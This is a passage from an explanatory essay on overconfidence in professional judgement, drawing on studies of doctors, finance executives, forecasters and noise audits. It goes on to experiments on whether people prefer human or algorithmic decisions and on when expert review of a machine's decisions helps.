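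The study compared 468 survival forecasts by 343 doctors with how long the patients actually lived. Half of the patients died within 24 days. Only 20% of the forecasts were off by no more than about a third of the actual survival time, while 63% were too long and 17% too short. Even when the researchers counted any forecast between half and twice the actual time as accurate, only 34% met that standard.

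On average, the forecasts were 5.3 times as long as the patients' actual survival, but patients who died very quickly account for much of that figure. A doctor who predicts 60 days for a patient who dies after three is wrong by a factor of 20. The researchers left out 117 patients who died before they could question those patients' doctors, so the doctors' true record was probably somewhat worse.

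Nobody asked the doctors how sure they were, so these forecasts do not measure calibration. A doctor who thought "three months, but I'm guessing" could be badly wrong without being overconfident. Optimism about a patient is also different from optimism about oneself. About three quarters of the doctors described themselves as optimists, and their forecasts were about as accurate as the other doctors'.

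The most experienced quarter of doctors made fewer errors, but doctors who had known the patient longer made more. The figure Christakis and Lamont give is a 12% increase in the odds of an overly pessimistic forecast for each year of acquaintance. They suggest that a doctor with less personal investment in the patient might forecast better. But reluctance to admit that somebody they knew was dying should have made doctors too optimistic, not too pessimistic.

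Doctors can also answer a simpler question, whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year. Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, combined data on 68,829 patients in 56 groups and found that doctors' answers identified 69% of those who died. In *The ‘Surprise’ Question in Haemato-Oncology*, 42 of the 81 patients whose deaths would not have surprised their doctors died within a year, as did 63 of the 591 other patients. These results don't show overconfidence either, because a doctor who thought a death only 40% likely might not be surprised by it.

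### Finance chiefs and the stock market

In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, to forecast the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the following year. Each gave a best guess, a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% range.

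The surveys ran every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011 and produced more than 13,300 forecasts. The actual return fell inside the executives' ranges only 36.3% of the time. Their average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, but the middle 80% of actual returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave ranges wider than 42.2 points.

This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, so there were only 40 returns to predict, and the one-year periods overlapped. The response rate was usually only 5% to 8%. In a survey from early 2008, none of the 280 executives gave a range that contained the return, because hardly anyone foresaw the financial crisis. But a few crashes cannot explain the whole result, because even in the calmest quarters only 59% of the returns fell inside the ranges.

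Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, added later surveys and found that the executives had become worse calibrated. Their ranges contained the actual return 24.0% of the time after mid-2011 and 31.5% over the whole period. Their average forecast was a 5.0% return, the same as the market's actual return. The executives were therefore too sure of their forecasts, but not too optimistic about the market. This is overprecision, the error that Moore and Healy's theory did least to explain.

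Many executives answered more than once, so the researchers could see how they responded when a result fell outside their range. On average, they widened their next range by about 15%, from 12.3 points to 14.3, but the range needed to more than triple. They widened it by about three points after their first miss and not at all after their ninth. Executives whose early ranges were the worst adjusted the least.

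Boutros and colleagues show that people who update their beliefs rationally can behave like this if they start out too sure. Someone who firmly believes that the market moves little from year to year will not change her mind much after one surprising return.

Executives who gave narrow ranges when forecasting the market were also too sure about their own firms' projects. Their firms tended to invest and borrow more, although the data can't show that overconfidence was the cause.

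### How far professionals expect to agree

Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, tested professional judgement without needing to know the right answer. They gave the same cases to many employees of a firm and measured how much the answers differed. They call this unwanted variation noise, and the test a noise audit. The noise index for two employees is the difference between their answers as a percentage of the average. If they value a case at $600 and $1,000, the difference is $400 and the average is $800, so the index is 50%. The index for a case is the average over all pairs.

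The audit shows that people are making errors even though it has no correct answers to compare their judgments with. Whatever the right value for that case is, at least one of the two employees is wrong by $200 or more.

The researchers audited two financial firms, with about 70 professionals taking part in one and 50 in the other. Executives had expected their employees' judgments to differ by 5% to 10%, but the measured averages were 48% and 60%. Among employees with at least five years' experience, the averages were 46% and 62%, so experience did not seem to help.

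Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein described an audit of an insurance company in their 2021 book *Noise*. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that the underwriters, who set the price of policies, differed by a median of 55% on identical policies, and the claims adjusters by 43% on identical claims. When the three authors asked 828 senior executives from various industries how much they expected expert judgements to vary, the median answer was 10%. Insurance Thought Leadership describes a 2015 study by Kahneman of 48 underwriters at a large insurer, in which executives had also predicted a difference of roughly 10%.

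Kahneman and colleagues think experienced professionals make this mistake because they trust their own judgement and also think their colleagues are intelligent, so they expect their colleagues to agree with them. This differs from the holier-than-thou bias because the executives were not rating their own decisions, and an expert can be badly overconfident without thinking herself better than anyone.

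Other research compared professionals' judgments with their own earlier ones. Kahneman and colleagues mention software developers who estimated, on two separate days, how long the same task would take. Their two estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.61.

### Weather forecasters and the value of feedback

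Weather forecasters have a much better record. The US National Weather Service has published rain probabilities nationwide since 1965, and forecasters can see how often it rained when they said 70%. Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed several American programmes in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature. In Murphy and Winkler's *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, forecasters answered the same kind of question as the finance executives, giving temperature ranges with stated probabilities.

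Published weather forecasts are not always well calibrated, however. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) checked a private company's forecasts for 42 American locations over 14 months. Short-range forecasts of a 40% to 90% chance of rain matched how often it rained, but those below 30% or above 90% did not. Overall, the company forecast too much rain. Bickel, Floehr and Kim attribute the company's results to its policies and tools, and note that it artificially avoids forecasting 50%. These figures may therefore be a poor measure of how well the company's meteorologists judge their own uncertainty.

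Weather forecasters have several advantages over doctors and judges. They give a probability of rain every day and usually learn within a day or two whether it rained. The result is clear, and their forecast doesn't affect it. They also make enough forecasts to see whether it rains more or less than 70% of the time when they say 70%.

Kahneman and colleagues argue that people become highly skilled when they practise in a predictable setting with immediate, clear feedback, and give chess and driving as examples. But drivers overrate their safety, so feedback on one part of a task may not improve judgement of another. Drivers notice at once when they steer badly, but they learn much less about their risk of a serious crash because serious crashes are rare.

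The finance executives had clear results too, since anyone can look up the S&P 500's return. But they had to wait a year for each result, and most made only a few forecasts. They also had to remember the range they had given to learn from a miss.

Doctors often learn late, or never, whether a diagnosis was right. A patient who gets worse may go to another hospital, and one who recovers may have done so despite the wrong diagnosis. According to a summary of *Clinical diagnoses and autopsy findings* (Tejerina, Esteban and Fernández-Segoviano, 2012), autopsies help doctors improve but are becoming less common in the United States.

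Sometimes a decision prevents the person who made it from finding out whether it was right. Loan officers almost never learn what happened to applicants they rejected. A judge who refuses bail cannot learn whether the defendant would have come back for trial, but if she releases him and he disappears, she may well hear about it. She can therefore discover that she was too lenient but not that she was too harsh, so she may become stricter without becoming more accurate.

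### The Dunning–Kruger effect

In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. They tested students on logic, grammar and humour and asked them how they compared with others. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd.

Dunning and Kruger's explanation was that people need much the same skill to do a task well and to recognise that they have done it badly. A student who doesn't know a rule of grammar won't notice when she breaks it.

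Critics argue that much of the pattern is a statistical artefact, because it would appear even if skilled and unskilled people knew themselves equally well. Suppose everybody's self-rating follows the same formula:

self-rating = 66 + 0.1 × (true percentile − 50)

The 66 reflects the better-than-average effect, since accurate ratings would average about 50. The 0.1 means people have only a faint idea of how good they are.

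| Group | Average true percentile | Average self-rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 12.5 | 62 | +50 |
| Second quarter | 37.5 | 65 | +27 |
| Third quarter | 62.5 | 67 | +5 |
| Top quarter | 87.5 | 70 | −18 |

The bottom quarter makes the largest error because its members are furthest from 66, not because they have less insight. This is regression to the mean. When two measures are weakly related, people with extreme values on one tend to be closer to average on the other. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski argue that regression and the better-than-average effect together explain most of the findings.

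Whether the overestimation is real depends on why self-ratings and test scores are weakly related. If the test is short and partly a matter of luck, some students in the bottom quarter were better than their scores, and their self-ratings were less mistaken than they look. But if the test is accurate and students can't tell how good they are, those at the bottom do overrate themselves by a wide margin. In that case the critics are right only that unskilled people are no worse than others at judging their own ability.

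The evidence is mixed on whether poor performers are especially bad at recognising their own mistakes. Some experiments suggest that they are worse at judging their own answers, but perhaps not by enough to explain the effect. Another study concluded that they lack information but assess themselves by processes just as good as other people's. Training people in logic made their self-assessments more accurate, which supports Dunning and Kruger's explanation.

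In the original studies, as in the table, the least skilled people still rated themselves below the most skilled, so the effect does not mean that incompetent people are more confident than experts.

This dispute matters less in practice than it might seem. If doctors' confidence is only weakly related to their accuracy, as in the experiment with trainee internists, the least accurate doctors will tend to be the most overconfident even if they are no worse than others at spotting their own errors, so patients can't rely on a bad doctor to sound unsure.

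### Elga's argument for lowering one's self-rating

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *On overrating oneself... and knowing it* (2003; published in final form in 2005) that people who accept that humans tend to overrate themselves should think less highly of their own abilities. He starts from the principle that people should not hold beliefs that go against what they reasonably think their evidence supports. If a doctor accepts research showing that most people overrate themselves, and has no evidence that she is an exception, her evidence supports a lower self-rating.

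Elga illustrates the principle with a friend, Daria, who believed in astrology. She agreed that several studies were strong evidence against it and that she had no comparable evidence in its favour, but she went on believing just as firmly because it made her happy. Elga thought this plainly unreasonable, then realised he was doing much the same. He accepted the research on self-flattery but thought as well of himself as before. If he had learned that people overestimate the time they spend in lifts, he would readily have lowered his own estimate.

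Elga considers several excuses for not lowering one's self-rating. One is that the research is only about people in general. But a pilot who learns in mid-air that altimeters tend to read too high should lower his estimate of his altitude, even if he knows nothing special about his own altimeter. Another excuse is that people use different standards, as cautious and fast drivers do. Elga agrees that this explains some of the results, but people also misjudge things that have a fixed standard, such as how quickly they will recover from an illness.

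The third excuse is that the research was done on students and does not apply to people like oneself. Elga replies that researchers have found the same pattern among managers and university teachers, and he cites the survey in which 94% of professors rated their work above average.

That survey is weaker evidence than Elga assumed. Benoît and Dubra later showed that nearly everyone in a group can reasonably claim to be above the median. Calibration studies support his argument better and also suggest how large the correction should be. If all a doctor knows is that her colleagues are right 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, she should treat her own 90% confidence as 70%.

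The correction will sometimes be upwards. Kruger's students ranked themselves too low at chess and juggling, so by Elga's reasoning a student who learns this should usually raise her opinion of her juggling.

A doctor can become less confident in her diagnosis without abandoning it. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish an unreliable faculty, which does not track the truth well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to be wrong. A doctor who is right 70% of the time when she feels 90% sure is less reliable than she thinks, but she would do worse if she always chose the opposite.

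In reply to Elga, Brian (2004) suggested in *Self-Evaluation* that two American football teams could each rationally think themselves better than the other if each knew more about its own players. But if teams that expect to finish above their rivals are wrong more often than they predict, each has a reason to be less sure, however well it knows its players.

### Whether a track record makes someone an exception

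A doctor might reply that her own track record is evidence that she is an exception. If someone else has checked her diagnoses, this is a good reply, and Elga's argument allows for it. How much she should rely on her record depends on how long it is.

Suppose again that her colleagues are right in 70% of the judgements they hold with 90% confidence. Suppose also that this general figure deserves as much weight as 50 of her own cases. If she has been right in 45 out of 50 such judgements, her best estimate of her accuracy is:

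(0.70 × 50 + 45) / (50 + 50) = 80%

If she has been right 450 times out of 500, the same calculation gives 88%. The weight of 50 is an assumption. It should be larger if doctors differ little from one another, because an unusually good record is then more likely to be luck.

A weather forecaster can easily collect 500 scored judgements, but many doctors and judges have only their memory. Elga notes that people remember their successes more than their failures and overrate their own performance. A doctor's or judge's memory of her record may therefore contain the bias she wants to rule out.

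An expert can't measure her accuracy, even from a complete written record, if she decides for herself which answers were right. Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 scans and disagree about 20 of them, and nobody learns who was right. If each assumes her own reading was correct, each will count 20 errors by the other and none by herself. Each will conclude that she is the better radiologist, although neither has learned anything about her accuracy. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and disagreement*, uses a similar absurdity to argue that people should give the conclusions of an equally qualified adviser the same weight as their own.

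Independent checks can also miss most errors. Before relying on a record with no reversals or complaints, a judge or doctor should ask how likely she would have been to hear about a mistake.

Elga did not manage to lower his self-rating permanently. He rated himself lower when he thought about the research, but went back to his old opinion when he was giving a lecture or playing basketball. He considered this more reasonable than Daria's attitude because he corrected himself whenever he noticed the conflict. But a doctor makes most of her diagnoses while thinking about the patient, not about research on overconfidence.

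Cassam also doubts that self-knowledge can cure overconfidence. He argues that overconfidence makes it hard for people to detect their own overconfidence, and that even those who notice it and want to change may be unable to.

A fixed rule may work better than trying to feel less sure, and following one doesn't require people to change their opinion of themselves. Each year, a finance executive could ignore his own range and write down the one that contained 80% of past yearly returns, from a loss of 12.5% to a gain of 28.1%.

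## Experiments in which people choose between human and machine judgement

People who overrate their own judgement have an obvious reason to prefer it to a machine's, but finding people who do both does not prove that one causes the other. To test this, researchers would ideally change how highly people rate their own judgement and see whether their preference changed too.

Researchers also need to distinguish preferring oneself from preferring humans. Someone who refuses to ride in a robot taxi because she thinks she drives better should be just as reluctant to ride with a human taxi driver. If she accepts a human driver but refuses an equally safe robot taxi, her opinion of her own driving doesn't explain the difference.

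### Self-rated driving and self-driving cars

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three preregistered studies of this choice. In the first, 1,745 Americans from a nationally representative sample said how much safer than the average driver a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a car with a human driver. All participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

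The median estimate was 66% safer than average. Half of all drivers could be that much safer if a few terrible drivers caused most accidents. The scale also started at zero, so nobody could say they were worse than average. But only 7% of people answered below 10%, and they would have to crash about ten times as often as the average driver for everybody else to be right.

Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. An earlier RAND Corporation report had estimated that introducing the cars at that level of safety, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. But someone who really could prevent two thirds of accidents would be right to refuse a car that prevented only a tenth of them.

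People who rated themselves as safer drivers demanded safer cars, and their self-ratings predicted their answers better than age or gender did. The second study repeated the questions with 896 Americans, who this time rated themselves by estimating what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76% and the average was 72%.

The table shows how much lower the odds of accepting a ride at a given safety level were for people who rated themselves safer than that level, compared with people who did not. The figures are calculated from Shariff and colleagues' regressions and adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity and education. A level of 50 means half as many accidents as the average driver in the first study, and safer than half of all drivers in the second.

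| Safety level | Study 1: self-driving car | Study 1: human driver | Study 2: self-driving car | Study 2: human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −77% | −79% | −42% | −86% |
| 75 | −77% | −79% | −46% | −80% |
| 90 | −77% | −86% | −42% | −86% |

In the first study, people's ratings of their own driving predicted their demands on human and machine drivers about equally well. In the second, the ratings predicted demands on human drivers much better than demands on machines. These results are consistent with the idea that people who think they drive well are fussy about who drives them, but give no sign that they are especially fussy about machines.

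People generally demanded more of self-driving cars than of human drivers, but their self-ratings cannot easily explain that gap. The second study's figures may also be less reliable, because its question defined safety as a percentage reduction in the risk of death but required an answer in percentiles.

### Lowering people's opinion of their own driving

The correlation does not show that high self-ratings cause high demands. A cautious person may both drive carefully and want a very safe taxi. People answered both questions by moving a slider from 0 to 100, so those who tend to push sliders to the right would also produce a correlation.

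Shariff and colleagues therefore tried to change people's self-ratings in their third study, which had 1,925 online participants. They taught a randomly chosen half about the better-than-average effect, using looks, teaching and driving as examples. On average, those taught about it rated themselves safer than 61% of drivers, compared with 73% for the others.

The lesson also lowered the standard people demanded of human drivers. It had no statistically significant effect on the standard for self-driving cars, although the researchers had predicted that both would fall. Over the whole study, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

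The researchers chose at random who received the lesson, so the lesson must have caused the fall in demands on human drivers. But it may not have done so by changing what people thought of themselves. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted and given lower numbers throughout, though they should then have lowered their demands on self-driving cars too.

The result for self-driving cars is weak evidence against a causal link between people's self-ratings and the safety they demand of the cars. The published test statistics imply that demands on the cars fell about a quarter as much as demands on human drivers, but they are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall about two thirds as large as the one for human drivers. Participants who had the lesson still rated themselves well above average, so a fuller correction might have lowered demands on the cars further.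 Shariff and colleagues concluded that self-ratings may not have a tight causal effect on those demands.

Learning that people overrate their driving also widened the gap between the two standards. Participants became more willing to ride with a human stranger but hardly more willing to ride with a machine. If people preferred human drivers to machines mainly because they overrate themselves, the gap should have narrowed.

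Fear may explain part of the gap. The third study took place in May 2018, after fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber vehicles. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car had risen from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Participants were also imagining cars that hardly anyone could ride in yet. They might answer differently now that they can look up Waymo's safety record.

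### Betting on oneself or on somebody else

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked whether people distrust algorithms or merely trust themselves too much. In one experiment, 403 people estimated where an American state ranked by number of airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before estimating, half chose whether their bonus would depend on an algorithm's estimate or their own, and the other half chose between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's.

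The algorithm outperformed the human in both comparisons. Even so, 34% of people in one group chose their own judgement over the algorithm's, while only 12% in the other group chose somebody else's. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference shows that people are more reluctant to give up their own judgement than a stranger's. Participants were also more confident in their own estimates than in another participant's.

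Overconfidence may not explain all of that difference, because some people may simply enjoy betting on themselves, as Owens and colleagues argued about bets on rank.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey came closer to testing whether self-confidence causes people to reject a machine. Participants used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. After seeing how accurate their own forecasts and a statistical model's had been for 15 students, they chose which would determine their bonus for ten more.

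In one experiment, the researchers varied how participants earned a bonus. Some earned a dollar for each forecast within 20 percentiles of the right answer, while others had to come within five or were paid according to their average error. People with the easy target were more confident in their own forecasts, at 3.20 on a five-point scale compared with 2.67 for the rest. They were about as confident in the model as everyone else, but fewer of them chose it. In a statistical analysis, their higher self-confidence accounted for this difference.

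This is some of the best evidence that self-confidence affects the choice. But the researchers asked about confidence after people had chosen, and someone who has just bet on her own forecast may overstate her confidence in it. The easy target also changed the bet, because choosing the better forecaster matters less when almost any sensible forecast will win.

### People who overrate themselves and ignore good advice

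He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied how people used an AI system's advice on multiple-choice logic questions. The 249 participants answered each question, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was right on four of the first six questions. After those six, participants guessed how many of their final answers were right.

| Participants' guess | Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | Final answers correct |
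|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 72% |
| Accurate | 53% | 61% |
| Too high | 32% | 45% |

People who overrated themselves were much less willing to switch, and they did worse. He and colleagues concluded that overrating oneself leads people to rely too little on AI. But relying too little on AI could instead have led people to overrate themselves, because participants guessed their scores after seeing the advice.

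Suppose two people each guess that they got four questions right. One followed the AI's good advice and did get four, while the other ignored it and got three. The researchers would count the second person as overrating herself, although both made the same guess and hers was wrong because she ignored the advice.

Half of the participants then worked through four practice questions with explanations of their mistakes. Fifty of these people had overrated themselves on the first six questions, and their self-ratings became more accurate on the next six. They switched to the AI's answer 36% of the time, up from 31%, and their accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

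Among the 37 people who had underrated themselves, accuracy fell from 73% to 55% after the practice. The researchers suggest that learning they were better than they thought made some of these people too confident. Regression to the mean could also explain much of the fall. People whose scores beat their own expectations were probably partly lucky, so they would tend to score lower the next time. The same effect would make people who had overrated themselves seem to improve.

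Comparing participants with and without the practice avoids this problem. On the second set of questions, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in their use of the AI, by the strict threshold the researchers had set.

A better test would first measure professionals' accuracy and tell a random half of them their true scores. Everyone could then choose between their own judgement, a colleague's and that of a machine whose accuracy they knew. If learning their scores only made people switch from their own judgement to a colleague's, overrating oneself would not explain a preference for humans over machines.

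### Losing trust after a mistake

People may prefer human judgement for reasons unrelated to their opinion of themselves. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm when they see it make mistakes. In four experiments, participants who had seen the algorithm's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even though it outperformed them.

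The human forecasters made errors 15% to 29% larger than the model's when predicting students' success, and 90% to 97% larger when ranking states by number of airline passengers. Most participants who saw both sets of results saw the model outperform the human. Yet seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on the human.

In one of these experiments, the human forecaster was another participant, and seeing the model err still made people less willing to use it. They had no forecasts of their own to defend, so self-flattery cannot explain the result. The researchers also found that people avoided the model because they lost confidence in it, not because they gained confidence in the human.

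Self-flattery may add to the problem. People bet on the model less often when the alternative was their own judgement than when it was somebody else's. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people may be more averse to an algorithm that threatens to replace them, but caution that this comparison is between separate experiments.

### Wanting to adjust the answer

Many people will accept an algorithm if they can change its answers a little. In the first study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), 288 people predicted school students' results on a maths test. Only 32% chose to use a model's forecasts when they could not change them, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

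The size of the permitted change hardly affected how many people used the model. In a later study of 816 people, 47% used the model when they could not alter its forecasts. When they could, 71% used it if allowed changes of up to ten percentiles, 71% if allowed up to five, and 68% if allowed up to two. People allowed to move the forecasts by up to two percentiles moved them by only 1.33 on average.

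Overconfidence alone can't easily explain this. The researchers had told participants that the model's forecasts were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, so a change of two percentiles could correct only a small part of a typical error. Someone who believed her own forecasts were much better should have found such a small change nearly useless. Many people seem to want some control over the result, even if it makes little difference to accuracy.

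In a fourth study, people who had been allowed to make small adjustments to the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use the model again after seeing how it had performed. An employer could therefore make staff happier with a good algorithm by letting them adjust its forecasts slightly, without first persuading them that they are worse forecasters than they think.

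### Hoping for a near-perfect answer

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity*, Dietvorst and Bharti propose that people care less about each extra unit of error as errors get larger. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by five would matter more to people than the difference between forecasts that are off by 20 and 25.

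Suppose someone's dissatisfaction with a forecast equals the square root of its error. A model is always off by four, so her dissatisfaction with it is always two. A human forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by nine the other half. His average error is 4.5, which is worse than the model's, but her average dissatisfaction with him is only 1.5. She will choose the human even if she knows all these figures.

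Nine studies with 4,820 participants supported this account. People chose the method they thought more likely to give a near-perfect answer and, all else being equal, preferred the one whose performance varied more. They were also less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict. Outcomes in medicine and investing are often hard to predict, so people may reject good algorithms there without overrating human judgement.

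### Feeling that one understands human decisions

People also overestimate how well they understand other people's decision-making. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022) describes experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. Participants read about an expert or an algorithm that had to judge whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a scan showed disease, or whom to hire. They said they understood the human's decision process better than the algorithm's.

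The researchers asked other participants to explain how the expert or the algorithm would decide before rating how well they understood the process. People usually realize how little they know when they try to explain something. Ratings fell for both, but they fell more for the human expert, and sometimes the gap between the two disappeared.

Bonezzi and colleagues think that people assume experts reason much as they would. When participants learned that judging the risk of reoffending was easy for non-experts, they felt they understood the human expert better, but not the algorithm. They felt they understood a radiologist less well when they thought about how they differed from one.

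This means that people's view of themselves contributes to their preference for humans, but in a different way from the holier-than-thou bias. A patient can imagine how a radiologist thinks without believing that either of them is especially accurate. She may want a human to read her scan because she hopes for an explanation, although the radiologist may be no better than an algorithm at explaining the reasoning behind a conclusion.

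### Favouring whoever usually decides

People may judge algorithms harshly partly because they prefer the usual way of doing things. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, asked 594 Americans about a college that tested how well it could predict which applicants would fail to graduate. The admissions officer or algorithm making the predictions missed 16 of the 30 students who had failed.

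The researchers told some participants that colleges normally used human officers and others that they normally used algorithms. When humans were the norm, people rated the algorithm's mistakes 0.78 points worse than identical human mistakes on a six-point scale of seriousness and concern. The gap was 0.31 points when algorithms were the norm.

None of the participants had made the admissions decisions, so they weren't defending their own work. If the result holds outside the laboratory, people should resist algorithms less as they become familiar with them, even if they continue to overrate themselves.

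### When people prefer the machine

Many people do not favour human judgement. In other experiments by Logg and colleagues, people made an estimate, received advice and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured how far each person's answer moved towards the advice. For example, someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 153 has moved 50% of the way.

In one experiment, everyone received the same advice, but some were told that it came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm.

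| Task | Moved towards people's advice | Moved towards an algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 30% | 45% |
| Forecasting a song's place in the charts | 21% | 37% |
| Predicting whether one person would find another attractive | 26% | 38% |

Both labels were accurate, because the advice was an average of many people's answers, and averaging is a simple algorithm. The researchers asked 119 academics, mostly recruited through a society for research on judgement, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. The academics expected people to prefer human advice.

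People can trust an algorithm more than another person and still rely too much on their own judgement. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. Participants would have done best to adopt the advice almost entirely, but on average they moved their own estimates only 34% of the way towards it.

Recent reviews also find that the preference depends on the task. In *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were, on average, slightly averse to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, someone rating a human would give a higher score than someone rating an AI about 56% of the time. The three researchers argue that the aversion is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of study design.

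*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Jackson Lu, who co-wrote the paper, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and do not think the decision needs to be tailored to an individual. Otherwise, they prefer a human. For example, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales, according to MIT Sloan.

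Overrating oneself could still matter here, because a person who thinks too highly of human judgement will find AI less capable by comparison. The meta-analysis cannot test this, because coders' ratings of how capable AI seemed in each study do not show how highly the participants thought of themselves.

Reminding people of human failings can also make AI seem less worrying. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a preregistered experiment by Florian Stoeckel and colleagues with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Participants judged how likely they were to face discrimination from human recruiters and from an AI system when applying for a public-sector job. The researchers varied which they were asked about first.

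People who thought about human recruiters first were less concerned about discrimination by AI. Those who thought about AI first were more concerned about discrimination by humans. In both orders, the comparison made AI look better relative to humans.

These participants imagined themselves as applicants, so they had no decisions of their own to defend. The experiment did not test whether recruiters might accept that recruiters discriminate but believe that they themselves do not. People can also be less worried about AI without preferring it, and Stoeckel does not expect them to prefer it in every situation.

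Professionals may respond differently from the public. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting tasks to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The public gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to human advice, but the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

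Overconfidence could explain this, but the professionals may also have doubted that advice from an online forecasting tournament could teach them anything about their own field. The comparison of accuracy rests on only three forecasts, about Tesla's sales, sanctions for a cyberattack and Britain's departure from the European Union. Even if the professionals were overconfident, they largely ignored advice from both other humans and the algorithm, rather than favouring the humans.

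## What happens when people review or overrule machines

Experiments on preferences show when people would rather trust a human, but not how letting an expert review and possibly change a machine's answer affects accuracy. Researchers have compared experts with formulas for more than 70 years, and more recently have measured what experts add when they make the final decision.

### Experts, formulas and the broken leg

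In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. The experts and formulas predicted, for example, which students would do well and which prisoners would break parole. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all the studies, even though the experts often had more information.

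William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, and the two did about equally well in the rest. Experts did worse relative to formulas when they had information from an interview, though they might expect an interview to reveal what a formula misses.

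Formulas have the advantage of always giving the same answer from the same facts, while software developers and pathologists often disagree with their own earlier judgements.

Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows he has just broken his leg. She should ignore the formula because the broken leg is easy to verify, almost rules out the trip, and is too rare for the formula to include.

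The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout argue that experts who can overrule a successful formula usually do worse than if they had followed it, because they claim too many exceptions. An expert can find something unusual in almost any case, such as a defendant's manner, and if she is overconfident she will give it too much weight. She may even agree with Bishop and Trout about other experts while believing that her own exceptions are justified.

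### How many exceptions a reviewer can afford

Whether a reviewer improves a machine's decisions depends on three numbers. The machine errs at rate *e*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors, and wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct decisions. After review, the error rate is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds. Review therefore helps only if:

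*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

The table shows what this means for a reviewer who corrects 60% of the machine's errors in 1,000 decisions.

| Machine's error rate | Errors she corrects | Correct decisions she could spoil | Review helps only if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 of 200 | 800 | 15% |
| 5% | 30 of 50 | 950 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 6 of 10 | 990 | 0.6% |

A reviewer might correct 60% of a machine's errors but wrongly overrule 10% of its correct decisions. If the machine errs 20% of the time, she lowers the error rate to 16%. If she reviews a better machine just as well, one that errs 5% of the time, she raises the error rate to 11.5%, because the machine makes so few errors that she overrules more correct decisions than wrong ones.

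When there are only two possible answers, the condition is that more than half of her overrides must be right. She can check this by keeping a list of her overrides, if someone eventually finds out the right answers.

The formula counts every error equally, but a hospital might accept ten needless follow-up scans to find one missed cancer. A reviewer could then be worth having even if most of her overrides were wrong.

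### Judges who overrule a risk score

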